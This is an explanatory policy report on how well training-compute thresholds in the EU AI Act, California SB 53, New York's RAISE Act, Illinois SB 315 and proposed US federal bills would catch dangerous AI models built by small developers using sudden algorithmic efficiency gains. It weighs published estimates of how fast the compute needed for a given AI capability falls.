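# Can training-compute thresholds catch sudden algorithmic gains by small AI developers?

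## What a training-compute threshold is and which laws use one

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A training-compute threshold is an amount of training compute, set by lawmakers, above which a duty, a presumption or a ban applies to the model or its developer. The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes that use one. Lawmakers use these thresholds to identify the few general-purpose models that might help someone kill dozens of people or do a billion dollars of damage.

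Training-compute thresholds rely on the fact that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. This relationship holds only for a given training method, and methods improve. Improvements that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability are called algorithmic progress. A team with a modest budget and one very good idea might therefore build a dangerous model using far less compute than the legal threshold. How much this should worry legislators depends first on what the threshold measures.

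### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. The US statutes also count integer operations, which are the same kind of step on whole numbers. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare a FLOP count, which is a total, to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed. An NVIDIA A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024).

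Nobody has to watch the chips to get an estimate. For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, engineers use a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number in use.

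Suppose a start-up trains a model of 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^23 FLOP. That would take about 4,750 chip-weeks on A100s at full speed, or about twelve weeks on 1,000 A100s at 40% of full speed. This is one-eleventh of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and less than one-hundredth of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26, the start-up would have to train a model of about 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens.

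### The lines in force and the lines proposed

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to notify the government of any model above that threshold, report how they protected its weights (its trained parameters), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. No model on the market exceeded the threshold at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), which also finds no strong technical basis for the number. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

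The order is no longer in force, but California law uses its threshold of 10^26 operations. Pistillo and colleagues recount that State Senator Scott Wiener put the number into a bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Wiener's next attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

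The first version of New York's RAISE Act required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models that a developer made from a frontier model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, if the compute for that cost more than $5 million. In March 2026 the state replaced this with California's wording, now in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as narrowing who counts as a large developer. The loss of the distillation clause matters more for the problem of small teams. That clause could cover a cheap model because of where the model's abilities came from, and no other US text in the table below has a similar provision.

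Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. Its definitions match California's, and it also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares it with the state laws and finds that it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but, unlike them, does not count a developer with $50 million or less in revenue as a frontier developer. In July the two sponsors introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), without that revenue minimum at the lowest tier. The bill's definition of a frontier model misprints the threshold as "10✖26" operations,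 which literally means 260. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended figure and names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the target of the bill's preemption clause. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

| Law or bill | Compute line | Further tests | Main duties above the line | Status, December 2026 |
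|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer can rebut the presumption of systemic risk | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency report and incident reports; for large developers, a public safety framework and risk summaries | In force |
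| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | 10^26 | Same $500 million test; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | Close to California's, with incident reports due in 72 hours and a registration-style disclosure for large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same $500 million test | Close to New York's, plus a yearly outside audit for large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
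| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million to be a frontier developer | Close to the states', plus federally licensed auditors for large developers | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Over three years, at least $1 billion of AI spending and revenue above $50 million (large); $10 billion and $5 billion (very large) | Transparency and incident reports for all; framework and audit for large developers; a licensed verifier for very large ones | Introduced July 2026 |

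The European threshold differs from the others in how it works as well as in its level. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models. Because the legal category is based on capability, a model below 10^25 FLOP could still belong to it, but the threshold would not flag that model automatically.

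Drafters also have to decide which stages of training count. Under SB 53, the total includes compute from the original run and from later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes to the model. New York and Illinois use the same list. Recital 111 of the EU Act also lists generating synthetic training data, so the total could include some of the compute behind a distilled model.

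Heim and Koessler would count only the large initial run, because the research linking compute to performance concerns that run. They add that fine-tuning usually increases the total by only around 1% (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, so the total would have to be measured repeatedly. Their percentages are from 2024 and are out of date, because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. They also cite estimates that changes made after the initial run can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. The legislatures' broader count looks safer, although it measures the compute used and not the resulting improvement.

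SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of compute. If a small team downloads a model trained with more compute than the threshold and uses 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune it, the result is arguably a frontier model, since the original run counts. But the team has not itself used 10^26 operations, so on the plain wording the duties don't seem to apply to it.

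### Why legislators chose compute

The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply, because it chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. Heim and Koessler think this rules out capability tests as a first filter, at least for now, even though capability is closer to what regulators care about.

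Outsiders can also check a developer's compute figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm the figure without seeing the customer's code or data. California's legislators evidently wanted these properties, because SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions each year, to consider whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, how simple it is to determine this, and whether other parties can verify it.

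Training compute is also linked to capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, regular relationships between a model's training compute and its prediction error, and lower error tends to bring broader abilities. More capable models are more useful to criminals, and people rely on them more heavily, so their failures can do more harm. Training cost also rises with compute. Pistillo and colleagues consider it an advantage that a high threshold spares small companies, universities and individual researchers, because the developers above it are the ones who can afford compliance.

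Heim and Koessler add that the threshold is hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, but only for a given architecture and training algorithm. A different algorithm can let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute. They acknowledge this, but respond that efficiency improves step by step, so changes in the link between compute and risk "might occur gradually rather than abruptly". Pistillo and colleagues are a little less confident. They describe performance as following compute with occasional surprising leaps, and warn that an algorithmic innovation could significantly cut the compute an advanced model needs. Both positions were reasonable when they were published, and the case for a fixed threshold depends heavily on these changes being gradual.

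The other weakness is the deliberate exemption of small companies. A rule that exempts developers because they are small also exempts a small developer that has found a sudden algorithmic gain. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that "foundation models developed by smaller companies or that are behind the frontier" may in the future "pose significant catastrophic risk", and that the state may then need more legislation. For now, SB 53 only encourages developers to report safety incidents involving models below the compute threshold.

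### Scrutiny or prohibition

None of the laws in the table prohibits training a model above the threshold. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state statutes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. They propose that regulators use compute as an "initial filter" to choose which models to examine more closely. What the developer must do about any danger would then depend on that examination, which includes tests of the model.

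A stricter use of a threshold is to require government testing before a system goes on the market. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require this of developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The strictest use is a ban, which makes training above the threshold itself an offence.

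A threshold's errors have different consequences depending on whether it is used as a filter or a ban. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra paperwork, whereas a ban would forfeit all the model's benefits. If a filter misses a dangerous model, the government remains uninformed about it. If a ban misses one, the developer has lawfully built what the ban was meant to prevent. A ban also gives every developer a reason to search for methods that need less compute.

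A compute threshold used as a filter can also end up limiting which models a regulator can act against. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The finding doesn't depend on training compute, but because the power covers only frontier models, the Secretary couldn't use it on a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, however alarming the evidence.

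### When the rule misses

Four quantities are enough to state the problem exactly.

- C is the training compute that a developer uses.
- g is the compute-equivalent gain of its method: the factor by which an older, reference method's compute would have to grow to match the new one.
- E is the level of effective compute at which danger begins. Effective compute is C × g, the amount the reference method would have needed for the same result.
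- T is the legal line.

The rule misses a dangerous model when

C < T and C × g ≥ E.

The statutes can supply a definition of "danger." SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model might do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

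Nobody knows E. For the sake of an example, put it at 3 × 10^26 and take four invented developers.

| Developer | C (FLOP) | g | Effective compute | Dangerous? | EU line, 10^25 | US line, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory, reference method | 4 × 10^26 | 1 | 4 × 10^26 | Yes | Catches it | Catches it |
| Mid-sized company, better method | 2 × 10^25 | 20 | 4 × 10^26 | Yes | Catches it | Misses it |
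| Small team, same better method | 5 × 10^24 | 20 | 1 × 10^26 | No | Nothing to catch | Nothing to catch |
| Small team, much better method | 5 × 10^24 | 60 | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Misses it | Misses it |

The condition implies that a miss is possible only if g is greater than E/T, the safety margin between the threshold and the danger level. In the example, that margin is 30 in Europe and 3 in the United States. A developer needs a gain of at least E/C to reach the danger level, so developers with less compute need larger gains. The small team has a quarter of the mid-sized company's compute, so it needs a gain four times as large.

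The formula is a simplification. A method's gain varies with the task, and a small team would get less than a laboratory from a scale-dependent improvement, meaning one whose gain grows with the size of the training run. Distillation behaves like a high g, though the advantage comes from someone else's larger training run. The formula also leaves out inference compute, the computation spent on running a finished model, which can raise what the model achieves without changing C. Heim and Koessler list effective compute among the measures that track risk better than raw compute, but they say such measures are much harder to take. C can be calculated from a training plan, while finding g requires training models with and without the new method and comparing them.

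From here on, "small developer" means a team whose compute and spending are both far below those of the leading laboratories. Revenue alone is not enough to judge size, because a company can spend billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells anything. The small team in the table would need about 66,000 weeks of A100 time at 40% of full speed, which would cost roughly $22 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The FRONTIER Act's lowest spending tier starts at $1 billion over three years.

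A gain is "sudden" if it takes a developer across the safety margin before the people responsible for the threshold can react. SB 53's definitions come up for review once a year, so under that law a sudden gain is one that uses up the margin between two reviews and is well above the usual yearly trend. Steady progress also shrinks the margin, but a legislature can anticipate it and plan for it.

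## Estimating how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

A legislature can plan for steady algorithmic progress if it knows roughly how fast it is. Researchers usually give the rate as a yearly factor, r, by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls. If r is 3, a capability that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today will take 3 × 10^25 in a year and 10^25 in two. Published estimates of r run from about 1.6 to about 60. Some of that spread is statistical noise, but much of it comes from researchers using the term "algorithmic progress" for different measurements.

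### Matching an old model with less compute

The simplest method is to find the least compute now needed to match an old model. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They rebuilt popular open-source classifiers and measured the compute each needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, which is a halving about every 16 months, or an r of about 1.7. Their employer, OpenAI, compares this in its summary, *AI and efficiency*, with the 11-fold fall in hardware cost that Moore's law would have produced over the same years.

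A weakness of this method is that its estimate depends on the target. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, shows that the estimated pace can vary about tenfold with the benchmark and score chosen. If the target is easy, an early model can reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If the target is hard, an early model might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to algorithms.

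Dangerous capabilities are hard targets in this sense. The older method may never reach some of them, however much compute it uses, in which case the compute-equivalent gain, g, has no finite value. A rate measured on an easy target could badly understate how much a new method changes what a developer can do.

### A regression over language models

Instead of following one target, a researcher can fit a single equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did so with about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of performance was loss, a model's error in predicting the next token, on standard collections of English text. They started from a known scaling law and added time to it:

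L = L₀ + A / (N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again parameters and training tokens. Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. L₀ is a loss that no model can go below, and A, B, α and β are constants. The new parts, a and b, are growth rates that make a model published in 2020 behave like a larger model, trained on more data, from the reference year. Because training compute is about 6ND, the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of r = e^(a+b) a year.

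Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by checking how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. Their main estimate is that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which makes r about 2.8, a figure most people round to 3. The estimate is very uncertain. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The published version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which puts r anywhere from 1.5 to 64.

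People also cite the paper for a 22,000-fold gain. That number comes from extrapolating the estimated rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, which the researchers themselves call naive. The data contain no gain as large as 10,000-fold. The researchers also say their work gives no compelling evidence that a developer could match a very large model with an extremely small one by applying every modern improvement. Projecting a threshold's erosion over many years relies on the same kind of extrapolation.

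Two features limit the study's usefulness to legislators. It covers only pre-training, the large initial run, and leaves out the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the American statutes count. It also can't separate better algorithms from better data. If a developer filters out low-quality data and then needs half as many tokens, the equation records a doubling of efficiency.

### When better methods and more compute go together

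The regression also assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. But some developers have better methods than others, and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out how this affects the estimate.

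If developers with better methods also tend to use more data, the regression attributes the whole resulting drop in loss to data, because it has no measure of a developer's methods. It therefore overestimates the effect of data and underestimates progress over time. If developers with better methods tend to use less data, because they don't need as much to beat their rivals, the regression overestimates progress. Whitfill proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the sign of the error depends only on the sign of the correlation between the quality of developers' methods and the amount of data they use. In simulations with a true growth rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

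So the argument doesn't by itself establish that the published rate is inflated, but Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that it is. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary the data give a value of about 0.37 for β, the exponent that governs how much loss falls as data increases. The regression gives about 0.04. Estimated progress is the yearly fall in loss divided by β, so a value of β that is too low by a factor of nine inflates the estimate by the same factor.

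This ninefold error is in the continuous growth rate, not in r. An r of 3 corresponds to a growth rate of 1.1 a year. Dividing that by nine gives 0.12, which lowers r to about 1.13. If that were right, a threshold would hold for decades. Whitfill calls the calculation very much a first pass, and the two values of β could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

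Direct comparisons of models also make such a low figure hard to believe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as its GPT-3 of 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Anson Ho, a lead author of the regression paper, derives a rate of 2 to 5 times a year from such cases in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review from Epoch AI. He still calls Whitfill's note "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own regression.

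The regression ignores differences between developers, but those differences are what matters most for a small team with one very good idea. The rate r is an average for the field, whereas g, in the condition for a miss, is specific to one developer. One team can therefore have a very large g even when r is low.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on a fixed text is a long way from the ability to write an exploit or plan an attack. Benchmarks come closer, but models tend to reach the top of each one within a year or two, so no single benchmark covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by joining 38 benchmarks together. Each model gets one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, linked by

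score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and s sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The fit puts the models on a common scale, so two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

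The second step relates capability to training compute, C:

capability = k × ln(C) + q

The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute with an unchanged recipe, and q measures the quality of the recipe. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r = e^(Δq/k).

To avoid the correlation problem, the team estimated k from families of models that differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among models that set a new record for capability, q rose by 0.297 a year, so r is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Among models with the highest q of their time, whether or not they were the most capable, r is about 9, with estimates from 3 to 40. The second figure is the better guide for a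 threshold, because a developer who trains a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold needs an unusually efficient recipe but doesn't need to hold the capability record.

Everything here hangs on k, and k comes from twelve models. With LLaMA 2 alone, the higher of the two rates is 4 times a year. With LLaMA 3.1 alone it is 30, and the team could not explain why that family's slope was so different. They also tried other approaches:

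- Adding distilled models to the data gave about 5 times a year at the capability frontier.
- Estimating k from all models at once gave 3.5 at the frontier of recipe quality. The team expected this to come out low, because later models have both more compute and better recipes.
- An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20, with an interval of 7 to 40.
- Drawing lines directly through models of similar capability gave anything from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

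The ordinary regression is the design that Whitfill criticises, and its estimate of 20 is well above the 6 and 9 obtained by fixing k within families. This difference is in the direction expected from the first-pass calculation, but it only weakly confirms that calculation because the LLaMA 3.1 family alone also gives 20 at the capability frontier. The method also assumes that r is the same at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25, which the team did not have the data to check.

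### Catching up with a model that already exists

The highest widely circulated estimate covers only catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher measured this rate for models released between 2023 and 2025. Researchers at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed an international ban on training above a compute threshold.

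Scher took training-compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score levels, he picked the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The average rate, weighted by how much he trusted each level, was a 57-fold reduction per year (rounded to 60 in the title), and the median was 16-fold.

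Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. At a constant pace, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, using many more tokens, so it costs more to run. Some of the apparent reduction in training compute has shifted to inference.

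The individual trend lines are fragile because most pass through only a handful of models. One score level gave a rate of about 30,000 times a year, and leaving it out lowers the average from 57 to about 25. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. This shows that xAI used much more compute than another developer needed for a similar result, but treated as a trend, it would be a gain of 5^12, or 244 million times, a year.

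Taking other studies into account, Scher expected catch-up progress of about 20 times, rather than 60, over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

### Why the figures differ

Catch-up progress is faster than progress at the frontier partly because the follower knows that the capability is possible, may know how the leader achieved it, and can often train on the leader's outputs. This last method, distillation, can save a great deal of compute. Ho's review cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual way of counting leaves out the teacher's training compute, so the 33-fold saving counts as algorithmic progress. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing models' capabilities, but it can't take a developer beyond them.

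Data quality has a similar effect. At 10 times a year, efficiency should have risen a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. The two models' designs do not differ nearly enough to explain that. Ho thinks better data explains most of the gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily or generate for the purpose, and they spend billions of dollars on it. He is not certain that data can explain this much, because some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found fast progress.

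Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, roughly estimates the progress that remains when data cannot improve, using a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, to a set standard as quickly as possible. With the data and the model's size held fixed, progress was around 1.6 times a year. This result covers only one small model, and a contest of this kind would miss improvements that only help in large training runs. The second limitation is serious because, according to the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), measured gains depend strongly on the scale of compute.

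The estimate also depends on whether studies use loss or benchmarks. Loss measures pre-training, while benchmark scores also reflect what developers do afterwards, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Ho puts the one-off gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. But developers rarely publish how much compute they use after pre-training, so the benchmark studies include much of the improvement and little of the compute behind it. Developers also tune models to well-known benchmarks. For both reasons, the benchmark figures probably somewhat overstate how fast the total compute that SB 53 counts falls for a given capability.

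| Source | What it measures | r, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | One small language model, with data and size fixed | 1.6 | – |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training loss, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmarks, most efficient recipes | 9 | 3 to 40 |
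| Epoch AI (2026) | Ho's best guess, counting all training compute | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI (2025) | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted average); best guess 20 | 2 to 200 |

Several estimates fall near 3 times a year, but they have different bases and could agree by accident, so their agreement is not a good reason to settle on 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, lists three of them. The eight-month halving time, equivalent to about 2.8 times a year, is about loss in pre-training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year. "Price of Progress", a 2025 study, estimated about 3 from what companies charge for running models.

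Ho's figure of 10 is also a judgement, and he writes that it might change from day to day. Its advantage is that it covers the same compute as the American statutes. No later measurement has replaced it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60, drawn from the 2024 regression, Scher's analysis and Ho's review.

### How long a threshold lasts

If a capability takes C₁ FLOP today, then after t years it takes C₁ / r^t. Setting this equal to a lower amount, C₂, and solving for t gives the time until the lower amount is enough:

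t = ln(C₁/C₂) / ln(r)

For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the time until it needs only 10^24 is ln(100)/ln(r). The table also gives the times for the safety margins in the previous section's invented example, which were threefold for the American line and 30-fold for the European one.

| r, per year | Threefold fall (US margin) | 30-fold fall (EU margin) | 100-fold fall (10^26 to 10^24) |
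|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 years | 3.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 9 | 6 months | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 20 | 4 months | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 | 3 months | 10 months | 1.1 years |

The times depend on the logarithm of r, so they differ by a factor of less than four even though the highest rate in the table is 20 times the lowest. Across Ho's 80% interval, from 2 to 50 times a year, a hundredfold fall takes between 1.2 and 6.6 years. A legislator can't predict the year a threshold will stop working, but can be fairly sure that one written today with a hundredfold margin won't last fifteen years unless progress slows sharply.

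If the compute needed for a given capability falls ninefold a year, steady progress alone eliminates a margin as small as threefold in six months, halfway between two of California's annual reviews.

The formula treats r as constant, but gains that depend on scale may shrink as training runs get smaller. If they do, a small developer would need longer than the table shows. The formula also measures time from when a developer first reaches the capability at C₁. If that developer used an inefficient training method, as xAI apparently did with Grok 4, the first reduction in compute can take only weeks.

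A threshold set in dollars, or in chips of any type, also erodes as hardware improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. With an r of 3, the cost of a given capability then falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, and a hundredfold fall takes 3.4 years, compared with 4.2 for compute alone. New York's original threshold of $100 million in compute cost would have eroded at this rate. For a rule that counts chips of one type, only r matters. The same paper calculates that a model which took 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later. Hardware prices don't affect a threshold set in FLOP, but cheaper hardware lets more developers train models right up to it.

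The right rate depends on the drafter's question, which is usually how soon developers below the compute threshold will have a capability that a leading laboratory has today. A catch-up rate is appropriate here because these developers can use published methods, better data and the outputs of stronger models. A sensible planning assumption is that the compute needed falls 10- to 20-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take one and a half to two years, though Scher's interval runs from ten months to more than six years.

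Catch-up rates are too high for the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, because that developer has no stronger model to copy. The Rosetta Stone estimates of 6 and 9 fit this case better, because the main analysis left out distilled models. The regression's figure of 3 is a reasonable lower value for a law that counts only pre-training. Both sources describe the pace of a field in which the leading laboratories do much of the work, and a small team would have to outpace that field to reach the capability first.

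Someone drafting a threshold might also want to know how fast the compute needed would keep falling if developers had no better data and no stronger model to learn from. The closest estimate is Gundlach's 1.6 times a year, and at that rate a hundredfold fall takes almost ten years. This rate best matches the popular picture of progress through clever algorithms alone, but it is based on a contest on a single small model.

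## Judging whether small developers can find and use the gains

A small developer can benefit from the progress measured in the previous section only if the methods behind it work in training runs the developer can afford. To get a gain before anyone else, it must also be able to discover the method on its own budget. Many important methods have cost little to discover, but those that save the most compute do so mainly in large training runs.

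### Gains that grow with the training run

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 regression implies for 2012 to 2023. Their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, came out in November 2025, and they have since revised it. They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers undo one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. The test model was a Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with only 3.6 million parameters. No single improvement was worth as much as a factor of two:

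- Normalising the numbers inside the network before each attention step instead of after it: 1.87
- AdamW, now a standard procedure for adjusting the parameters, in place of the older SGD: 1.67
- Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing each token's position in the text: 1.44
- SwiGLU, a newer activation function (the formula applied inside each layer): 1.17
- Different schedules for how fast the parameters change during training: less than 1.05

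Multiplying such figures together overstates the total gain. For the switch from the LSTM (long short-term memory network, an earlier design for processing language) to the Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but when the team trained the complete old and new models, the difference was only 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than it did in a Model T, so swapping single parts exaggerates what each is worth.

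The team used estimates from other studies for improvements it could not easily test. These contribute further factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. They bring the total gain to about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small.

To look for the rest, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted each design's results with the equation

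L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the team's estimate of the loss that no model can go below. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A Transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version, which suggests that those improvements cut the compute needed by roughly the same factor at any scale.

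Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C), because one number can't describe an advantage that grows with scale. If the old method needs C FLOP for some result, the new one needs C / f(C). The function is constant for a method that helps equally at every scale and rises with C for a scale-dependent improvement.

This changes the condition for a miss, which treated g as a fixed number. Setting the two fitted curves equal shows that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.39, where C is now the compute of the developer using the Transformer and the exponent is 0.093/0.067 − 1. A developer with a hundredth of the compute would therefore get about a sixth of the gain.

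When the team extends the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which it takes as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain. A further 3.7-fold comes from "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. The team calculated this part from published formulas without running experiments. Everything else contributes 2.6-fold, most of it an assumed doubling from mixture-of-experts. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and 22,000 is 6.5 times larger. At 10^16 FLOP, the same reconstruction gives only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that the team estimates Moore's law alone would have brought in ten years.

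The measured rate also depends on the reference method. If a developer trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute each year but never changes the recipe, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the Transformer's existing advantage over LSTMs increases with compute. Measured against ordinary Transformers, its efficiency advantage stays at 2-fold, so the growth rate is zero. A drafter who applies a historical rate to a developer with a fixed budget may therefore be crediting it with gains that came from others' growing budgets.

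### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. The final runs took three days on eight NVIDIA chips of a type introduced in 2017. The study's findings about 2023 budgets are all extrapolated from these experiments. Ho, who reviewed an earlier version for Epoch AI, objected to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and pointed out that the degree of scale dependence could change with scale.

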